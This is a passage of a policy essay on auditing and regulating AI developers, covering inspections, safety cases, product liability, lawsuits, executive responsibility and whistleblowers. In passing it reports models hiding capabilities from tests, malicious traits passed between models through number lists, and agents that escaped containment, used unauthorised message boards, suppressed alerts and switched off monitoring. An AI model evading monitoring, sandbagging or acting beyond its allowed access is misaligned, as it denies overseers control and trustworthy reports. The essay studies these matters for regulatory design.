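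A standard that works for unknown reasons is hard to copy. For example, the coverage rule for Level A software requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Rushby points out that, besides encouraging thorough testing, the rule makes engineers write very detailed requirements, because they derive the tests from them, and exposes code that can never run. A regulator that replaced the rule with a cheaper test could lose both benefits without noticing.

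The incidents also show that the standard is weakest on requirements. According to Rushby, essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. An AI developer would therefore get the least help with requirements, which are also the hardest part for it.

### Workplace inspections that reduced injuries

There is better evidence that inspections change what companies do. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, the injury rate at inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The true fall in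 injuries could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to more than 15%, and the fall in costs from about 8% to 40% or more.

The agency picked workplaces at random, but the researchers did not know which other workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industries and regions. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate", though it accepted that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, studied a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. It found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a 9% fall.

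These studies and the experiment in Gujarat, where better auditing led factories to pollute less, make a good case for competent inspections. They are less helpful for judging a product from its maker's records. A safety inspector can see an unguarded saw and order the employer to fix it, and injuries are common enough to count, but an examiner of an AI developer deals mostly with records, and the worst harms from AI have never happened. A regulator could reasonably cite these studies to justify regular examinations, but not to justify trusting a company because its last examination went well.

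### Inspections that predicted recalls, until the inspector came back

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examines whether an inspector's verdict on a medical-device plant predicts the quality of its products. It links FDA inspections to later recalls, using data from 2000 to 2006 on 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants.

The inspection verdicts predicted recalls. In one model in the study's online appendix, a recall was about a third less likely at any given time after an inspection that called for no action than after one that called for official action.

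The prediction became unreliable when the same investigator kept returning to the same plant. Compared with a first visit, the recall hazard was 21% higher after the investigator's second visit and 57% higher after the third, regardless of the inspection's outcome. The 57% figure is less certain because it is based on only 171 third visits. In a press release that DOTmed published as *New study reveals medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), Siemsen suggests that managers get to know the investigator and relax their standards.

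Some details in the appendix fit this explanation. Returning investigators were about as likely as new ones to call for official action, so they do not seem to have become more lenient in their recommendations. The hazard rose only when the same person made consecutive visits, and it was lower if someone else had inspected the plant in between.

The study cannot prove that familiarity caused the recalls, because the FDA did not assign investigators at random. The agency may have sent the same investigator back to plants it was worried about, although the analysis adjusts for each plant's recent recalls. Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of quality, because a careful company will find and recall faulty products that a careless one might miss.

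Ball and colleagues estimate that never sending an investigator to the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 per recall. An AI regulator with eleven examiners and eight developers would soon run out of examiners who hadn't already visited a given developer. But two teams of five could alternate at each developer, so that at least no examiner would visit the same one twice in a row.

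### Certified voting machines with serious flaws

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine three electronic voting systems that the state had already certified. Wagner, who led the review of source code and documents, wrote in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* that all three had significant security problems, including the use of "diebold" as a password in the system made by Diebold.

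The team that read the code of another system, made by Sequoia, had eight members and about six weeks for more than 800,000 lines. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007), in *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*, explain that they concentrated on the parts most likely to affect security and reliability. They repeatedly found that the code did not match its description:

- A specification promised an encryption method called Triple DES, but the code used the much weaker single DES.
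- A comment in the code described a password as encrypted, but the program had only added the same few characters to the end of it.
- A manual claimed that nobody could introduce malicious software into the touchscreen machine, and the team found several ways to do so.
- In the device that prepared voters' cards, a function that appeared to log events recorded nothing.

Some features could never have worked, so nobody could have tested them properly. The test plans that the team saw seemed mainly to check that correct inputs gave correct results, which is of little use against someone who deliberately enters bad data. Blaze and colleagues concluded that the independent testing behind the certificate had either missed the problems or failed to get them fixed.

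According to the California Secretary of State, Bowen withdrew approval of the three systems in August 2007 and reapproved them under stricter conditions. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that the teams that attacked the machines ignored any protection that counties might have added, such as locks and seals. The review therefore did not show that stealing an election would have been easy.

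The case is a strong argument against relying on certificates and manuals, but a weaker one against process audits, because a good audit might have revealed a problem. The material Sequoia's reviewers received included no records of internal tests on individual parts of the program. Before reading any code, a process auditor could have asked for those records and made a finding if the company had none. But the reviewers could prove the manuals wrong only because they could read the program, and an examiner could not read a model's weights in that way.

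### Symbolic compliance

A company can also satisfy an examiner without making its product safer. In "symbolic compliance", a firm sets up the committees, documents and reviews that the regulator expects, but keeps making the same decisions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) cites Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law as an example. When a law is vague, firms create formal procedures, and courts may accept these as proof of diligence even if nothing else has changed. Waldman later described the same pattern in privacy law.

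Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of how companies practise "responsible AI", a term that covers fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. They report progress in recent studies, which describe more specialised staff and more routine documentation, which now counts towards some employees' performance targets. But more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work low priority, and many practitioners fear that it is turning into a "check-the-box" exercise. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair, so an examiner who only counted the tests would probably judge their work too favourably.

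The review is good evidence that symbolic compliance is a risk, but it can't show how common it is or how often documentation has made an AI product safer. Most of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Few looked at generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because so little exists.

Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of demanding exhaustive reports. An examiner could pick ten risks from a developer's list and ask what the company changed in response to each. If every answer is a meeting or another document, the process has probably not affected the product. Paperwork may still be useful because, according to the review, employees who want more money and staff for safety work often persuade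 their managers by pointing to current or expected regulation.

### Why a trained model is a harder case

A developer can follow every step of a training plan and still get a model with unintended traits. For example, chatbots trained to sound warm have made more errors.

In a stranger example, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025). They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on them. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

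The researchers repeated the experiment with a model that earlier training had made malicious, and filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from harmless models.

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so something similar could happen by accident. An examiner would find a documented filter, logs showing that it ran, and a dataset containing only numbers, and every step would comply with the plan.

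Process rules can address a problem like this once researchers have found it. The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not share a starting point, so a developer can reduce the danger by recording which model wrote each dataset and checking for a shared starting point. But nobody could have put that rule into a standard before the discovery, and there are presumably other problems that researchers haven't found.

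### Evidence about the product itself

In 2007, when it was considering only ordinary software, the National Research Council accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but judged the link too weak to count as evidence that a particular system is dependable. It added that "an organization with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software". Factory inspectors can test a few items and draw conclusions about the rest because the same process turns out thousands of identical items, but software teams rarely build the same thing twice.

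The committee wanted developers to state explicitly what their system will do and under what conditions, and to supply evidence for those claims. The developer would have the burden of proof but could choose its own methods. The evidence would combine tests with analysis, since tests alone are rarely enough for a critical system.

A safety case, like the one British regulators demanded for Sizewell B, organises such evidence into a written argument that an examiner can check for weak steps. Rushby points out that a standard such as DO-178B also rests on an argument, but that argument is largely unwritten.

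The developer in the invented examination might have claimed that its released model would succeed in fewer than 15% of attacks on a typical company's network. To support this, it would have had to show several things:

| What the developer must show | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15% of the test attacks succeeded | Raw logs of every attack | Product test |
| It tested the model that it released | Matching fingerprints of the weights | Engineering record |
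| It reported every test that it ran | The computing system's own list of jobs | Engineering record |
| The simulated network resembles real ones | Comparison by outside security specialists | Expert judgement |
| The model did not hold back | Repeat tests on a more realistic network | Product test |

The 60 crashes would have left the first row in doubt, and the second row would have failed because customers were using checkpoint 43. The last row would be weak at any developer today, since a model may recognise even the more realistic network as a test, but in a checklist that row would get the same tick as the others.

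Safety cases can also be useless. Rushby notes that after a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. A company that writes its own argument will naturally look for evidence that supports it. Rushby adds that a standard draws on the experience of a whole industry, whereas a safety case may draw on that of only one team. An AI regulator could combine standards with safety cases by setting a few evaluation rules for all developers and requiring each developer to make its own argument for the rest.

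The National Research Council suggested that reviewing a safety case should cost no more than about a tenth of what it cost to write. It also warned that developers can usually afford convincing evidence only for small components, so each critical property should depend on as few of them as possible. A frontier model is far from a small component. For some risks, a developer could instead rely on a limit outside the model, such as a mechanism that cuts off its network access. The safety case would then mostly concern that limit, but the product would be less useful to customers who want an agent to use the web.

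### Does the record show that the tests are believable?

A defender of process audits can accept all of this and still argue that product tests are worth little without such audits. The National Research Council partly agreed. It expected every case to use evidence about the process, for example to show that the software in use is the software the developer tested.

Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten is unsafe, and that a set of tests passes 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. If a model passes, the chance that it is unsafe drops from 10% to about 3.4%. But if the developer repeated the tests until it got a pass, or tested a different version of the model, the chance stays close to 10%. An examiner can read the developer's record of the testing to find out which figure applies.

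Even perfect records can't bring the chance that a passing model is unsafe below 3.4%, because that minimum depends on how often the tests miss unsafe models. If unsafe models learned to recognise tests and 60% of them passed, the minimum would rise to 6.6%. A process audit can show whether the developer looked for this problem and what it found, but solving it requires better tests.

The reply therefore succeeds, but it supports a narrower use of process audits than the regulator might like. A good record is a reason to take a developer's test results seriously, but the regulator still has to judge whether those results are good enough.

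### The cost to small companies

Documentation duties may also do harm by favouring large firms, because much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size. If keeping adequate records takes four people who cost $200,000 each, the bill is 0.16% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 16% for one that takes in $5 million. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners at start-ups often see the value of checking their models but have little time for it, because the company is struggling to survive.

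Lawmakers have mostly responded by exempting smaller companies. The audit duty in Illinois and the RAISE Act in New York cover only developers with large revenues, and the EU's AI Act lets small companies submit simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems. This addresses most of the objection for frontier models, but it leaves out any small company that builds a dangerous model.

In the California study, Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspected firms lost sales, jobs or creditworthiness, or were more likely to close. The firms studied each had a single site, and some had as few as ten employees. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. But the study measured the effect of being inspected under rules that already applied to everyone. It did not measure the cost of complying with the rules, and an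 AI start-up would have to create records that it might not otherwise keep.

The National Research Council argues that small firms can gain from having to produce evidence. Buyers usually can't judge the quality of software before they use it, so they choose well-known brands, and a new company with a better product has no way to prove it. If developers make explicit claims and let others inspect the evidence, the new company can compete on quality. For example, a hospital choosing between a famous laboratory's model and a start-up's could compare how often each gave dangerous advice in tests that an outsider had checked. The comparison would be possible only if the famous laboratory had to show its evidence too.

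## What follows a bad finding: orders, fines, lawsuits and personal responsibility

In the invented examination, the developer released checkpoint 43 untested, and the examiner later found that it succeeded in far more attacks than the safety framework allowed. Customers would still be using it when the examiner's report came out, so the regulator should deal with the danger first and the breach of the framework second. It could require the developer to block hacking requests more strictly, or to go back to an older model until a new version passes.

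The developer would then answer each finding in writing and propose a corrective plan. US medical-device companies have 15 working days to do this if they want the FDA to consider their reply before it decides whether to send a warning letter. A good plan removes the cause of the failure. Here the chief risk officer did not know which checkpoint the company was releasing. Having the release software block any model whose fingerprint differs from the one in the test report would be a stronger remedy than promising to remind staff of the rules.

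The examiner should check the fix after the developer has released another model or two, because nobody can tell whether a new procedure works until staff have used it. If the procedure works, the regulator closes the finding and publishes it with the developer's reply. If the developer has done nothing, or the same failure comes back, the regulator can turn the plan for the fix into a binding order and seek a penalty if the developer violates it.

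Some laws let authorities go to court sooner. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). From January 2027, the unit can sue large developers that fail to send required reports or make materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, roughly the price of one broad audit, and $3 million for each later violation.

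### Facebook under order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, so it negotiates an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC has taken Facebook through this whole sequence. In November 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. The resulting order, final in August 2012, was to last 20 years and required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to report on it every two years.

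Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. But in December 2015 Facebook had learned that the maker of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The quiz had collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken it. The public learned the scale of this only in 2018, from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

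PwC probably missed the problem because it mainly tested the controls that Facebook described. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had not screened outside developers before giving them data and had enforced its rules inconsistently, often depending on whether a developer was valuable to the business. An assessor could confirm that the rules existed without noticing either problem.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to settle with the FTC. Under a new order, the assessor must gather its own evidence and may not rely primarily on what managers say. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance every quarter, and a false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not hold Zuckerberg to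 account for what had already happened.

The stricter assessments seem to have worked better. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of breaking the new order, citing the assessor's finding of gaps in the company's privacy programme. Meta disputed the accusation. This was almost twelve years after the first complaint, and a frontier AI developer releases many models in that time.

Orders also need to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it demanded a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what LabMD had to do. Choi's complaint about vague standards applies to orders too. The FTC has since written more specific ones. An order to an AI developer should name steps that a court can verify, such as requiring staff to compare fingerprints before each release.

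### Suing under Europe's new product law

People harmed by a product can use the same records in court. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

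A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, it would not help a customer whose AI agent lost their money but caused no other damage. It also gives no claim to a company whose network an agent has broken into.

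Suppose a health app built on a language model tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a drug. The patient sues and presents screenshots of the advice and a hospital report. If these make the claim plausible, the court must require the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as its tests on dosing questions. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

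The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, its link to the damage, or both, if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a claimant such as a patient cannot explain what a model's weights do. The company may rebut any of the presumptions.

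The disclosure rule covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a developer that never logged its tests can truthfully say it has nothing to hand over. The patient might still succeed through the rule on excessive difficulty, but would have to show that a defect was likely. Legal duties to create logs, like those in the AI Act, therefore make the directive more useful to claimants.

The directive also does little about accidents during development, because a company can avoid liability by proving it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. After the summer's break-ins, some members of the European Parliament want new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called for a law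 covering testing and development, while the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an accident during testing, the July attack on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

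The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI admits it lost control of agents counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement to the public as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of the misleading materials it had sent out about surgical mesh.

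OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California's suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The engineering record will probably decide much of the case:

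| Allegation | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI could have foreseen the attack | Risk assessments for the hacking tests, reports of earlier escapes, warnings from staff |
| The test environment was flawed | Network settings in July, design reviews, attempts by staff to break out |
| OpenAI broke its own policies | The policies in force in July, with approvals and waivers |
| OpenAI missed warning signs | Alerts, with the time at which anyone opened them |
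| Its public statements were misleading | The full list of incidents and the rule for what counted as one |

Evidence on the first allegation may matter most, especially evidence of who at OpenAI knew before July that agents were using unauthorised message boards. The absence of an alert will not prove that nothing happened. According to Boone, OpenAI said in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

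California's complaint that OpenAI removes protections during experiments seems weaker, because testers, including governments, often have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The stronger question is whether OpenAI then contained and monitored the agents well enough. California also contrasts the 80 losses of control with the 27 that OpenAI had made public. The gap looks bad, but it might partly reflect different definitions of an incident. The underlying reports would show whether it does.

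Bonta says that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows how much an attorney general can ask for. It orders OpenAI to describe every safety measure around the tests, hand over documents about how it discovered the intrusion, and identify everyone who had raised a concern about the safety of testing. OpenAI must also supply every earlier version of each document. If it has destroyed one, it must name the person responsible and give the date and reason.

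Private plaintiffs are also relying on the development record. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o chatbot into one week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled the safety team. Test plans and release approvals should show whether this is true. Even if it is, the plaintiff would have to connect the shortened testing to the harm. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes the legal theories in a similar case as untested.

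### Who should answer?

Bryson would hold the company liable. She told InfoQ that some people put too much responsibility on programmers, even though there is no one-to-one link between programmers and faults. A company that builds on someone else's model should still answer to its customers, and recover the money from the supplier through their contract. This approach suits the invented examination, where no single person caused the failure and an injured customer should not have to work out which employee to sue.

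DataIQ reported that Bryson, in an earlier talk while at the University of Bath, suggested that computer science graduates might need licences, as architects do, and that some products might need inspections, as buildings do. The two positions are compatible because a licensed architect's firm can still be liable. The best argument for licensing is that it helps an engineer who wants to refuse to sign off on something. If only a licensed engineer may sign a safety evaluation, a manager cannot simply ask someone more obliging to sign, because anyone who signs a bad evaluation risks their career.

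At a British meeting of engineers and officials, recorded in BCS's *AI Regulation*, Carolyn Ten Holter of Oxford University supported certifying engineers and developers to build trust. Ibrahim Habli, a safety specialist at the University of York, warned that a certificate does not always mean competence. Licensing ordinary software engineers has also proved difficult. An American exam began in 2013, and its organisers dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Most states let people write software without a licence, so few had a reason to sit the exam. An AI exam would also need agreement on what a competent evaluator knows, and the field is changing too fast for any agreement to last long.

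Making named executives responsible puts pressure on the people who control budgets and launch dates. Shareholders pay a company's fine, often after the managers who caused it have left. Since 2016 British banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can punish a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

In one case under this regime, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts for days or weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready. The chief risk officer in the invented examination had a signed test report, but could similarly be asked whether they took reasonable steps to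 find out which model it described.

Executives who are held personally responsible may protect themselves by collecting signatures from the people below them. A company might also name a responsible manager who has no power to stop a release. It helps that British regulators approve senior managers in advance, and an AI regulator could likewise refuse anyone who cannot show they have that power. American authorities have no such regime for AI, but the Florida Attorney General is seeking to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in a suit over ChatGPT.

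A professional standard of care would work through negligence law. Courts ask what a competent doctor would have done, and could likewise ask what a competent evaluation designer would have done. This lets the standard develop case by case, without waiting for a legislature, and leaves room for honest disagreement among experts. Its weakness is that everyone in a young industry may be careless in the same way, but courts can find a company liable even when it followed common practice. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried them. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a necessary precaution.

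The company should probably pay the victims in every case, with personal penalties mainly for the executive who approved the release and for anyone who falsified a record. Penalizing engineers for ordinary mistakes would do more harm than good, since investigators need them to explain what went wrong. At the BCS meeting, the systems engineer Chris Elliott gave the model of aviation, where investigators look for the cause of a crash rather than someone to blame.

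### Should good practice protect a company?

Developers would invest more in good practice if proof of it protected them in court. Fairness is another argument for such protection, since a developer that filtered its data carefully could not have known, before researchers discovered it, that lists of numbers generated by one model can pass on its harmful tendencies to another. American law already gives some makers this kind of protection. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot bring state-law claims against the maker of a high-risk medical device over its safety if the FDA approved the device after a full review. In 1996 the Court had refused the same protection for devices that the FDA cleared because they resembled older ones.

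That distinction is sensible because the protection depends on how closely the regulator examined the product. An audit that only checks whether a developer followed its own framework is a much weaker reason for protection, because the developer could write an undemanding framework, follow it perfectly and leave injured people without compensation.

The EU directive does not accept good practice as a defence. A company escapes liability if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Under the second rule, the developer in the number-list example might escape liability before the discovery was published, but not afterwards, even if its engineers had never read the paper.

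A reasonable compromise would be to let good practice reduce fines and protect individuals from personal penalties, while still requiring the company to compensate the people it hurts. The developer would have a reason to keep good records, and victims would not bear the losses from mistakes nobody could have foreseen.

### Penalties and missing records

Harsh penalties can make a company write less down. In a case brought by Epic Games, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had let employees' chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours, although it had a duty to preserve them. Some employees had deliberately moved sensitive discussions to these chats. The judge told the jury it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

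The penalty for destroying a record has to be high because the regulator may never discover the deletion. Suppose a log would prove a breach that carries a $100 million fine, and the regulator has a one in four chance of discovering that the company deleted it. Deleting the log is then worthwhile for the company unless the penalty for deletion exceeds $400 million, which is the fine divided by the chance of discovery. The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for withholding documents as for other breaches, so some temptation remains unless discovery is almost certain. Copies of logs that the developer cannot edit would make discovery more likely, probably at less cost than raising the fines.

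Regulators can also encourage people to report their own mistakes by treating those mistakes more lightly. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI regulator could reduce the fine for a developer that reports an escaped agent within days, and withdraw the reduction if the developer leaves something important out of the report.

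### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell an examiner which records are missing. In 2022 Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, alleged that the company had never complied with its 2011 FTC order, although the order required outside assessments. In the invented examination, someone on the testing team could have told the examiner about the unreported run of 30 March before the examiner compared any lists. Bryson thinks an engineer who sees a problem may have a moral obligation to report it.

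California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who uses it monthly on the company's response, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. An engineer who runs the computing cluster and notices a deleted log may fall outside this group. The state's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer only if they reasonably believed that the company had broken a law. EU protection is wider. Since August 2026, it has covered contractors and former staff, as well as employees, who report breaches of the AI Act.

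An internal reporting channel protects employees only if managers respect it. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. Investigators can also discourage reports. Alabama has good reason to ask OpenAI who raised concerns about testing, but the company has to compile the list of names, and an engineer who expects to be on a future list may avoid raising concerns in writing. A regulator could instead ask for the concerns without names and let employees contact its examiners directly. It would still have to check what employees report against the logs, since they may have seen only part of a decision or have a grievance against the person who made it.
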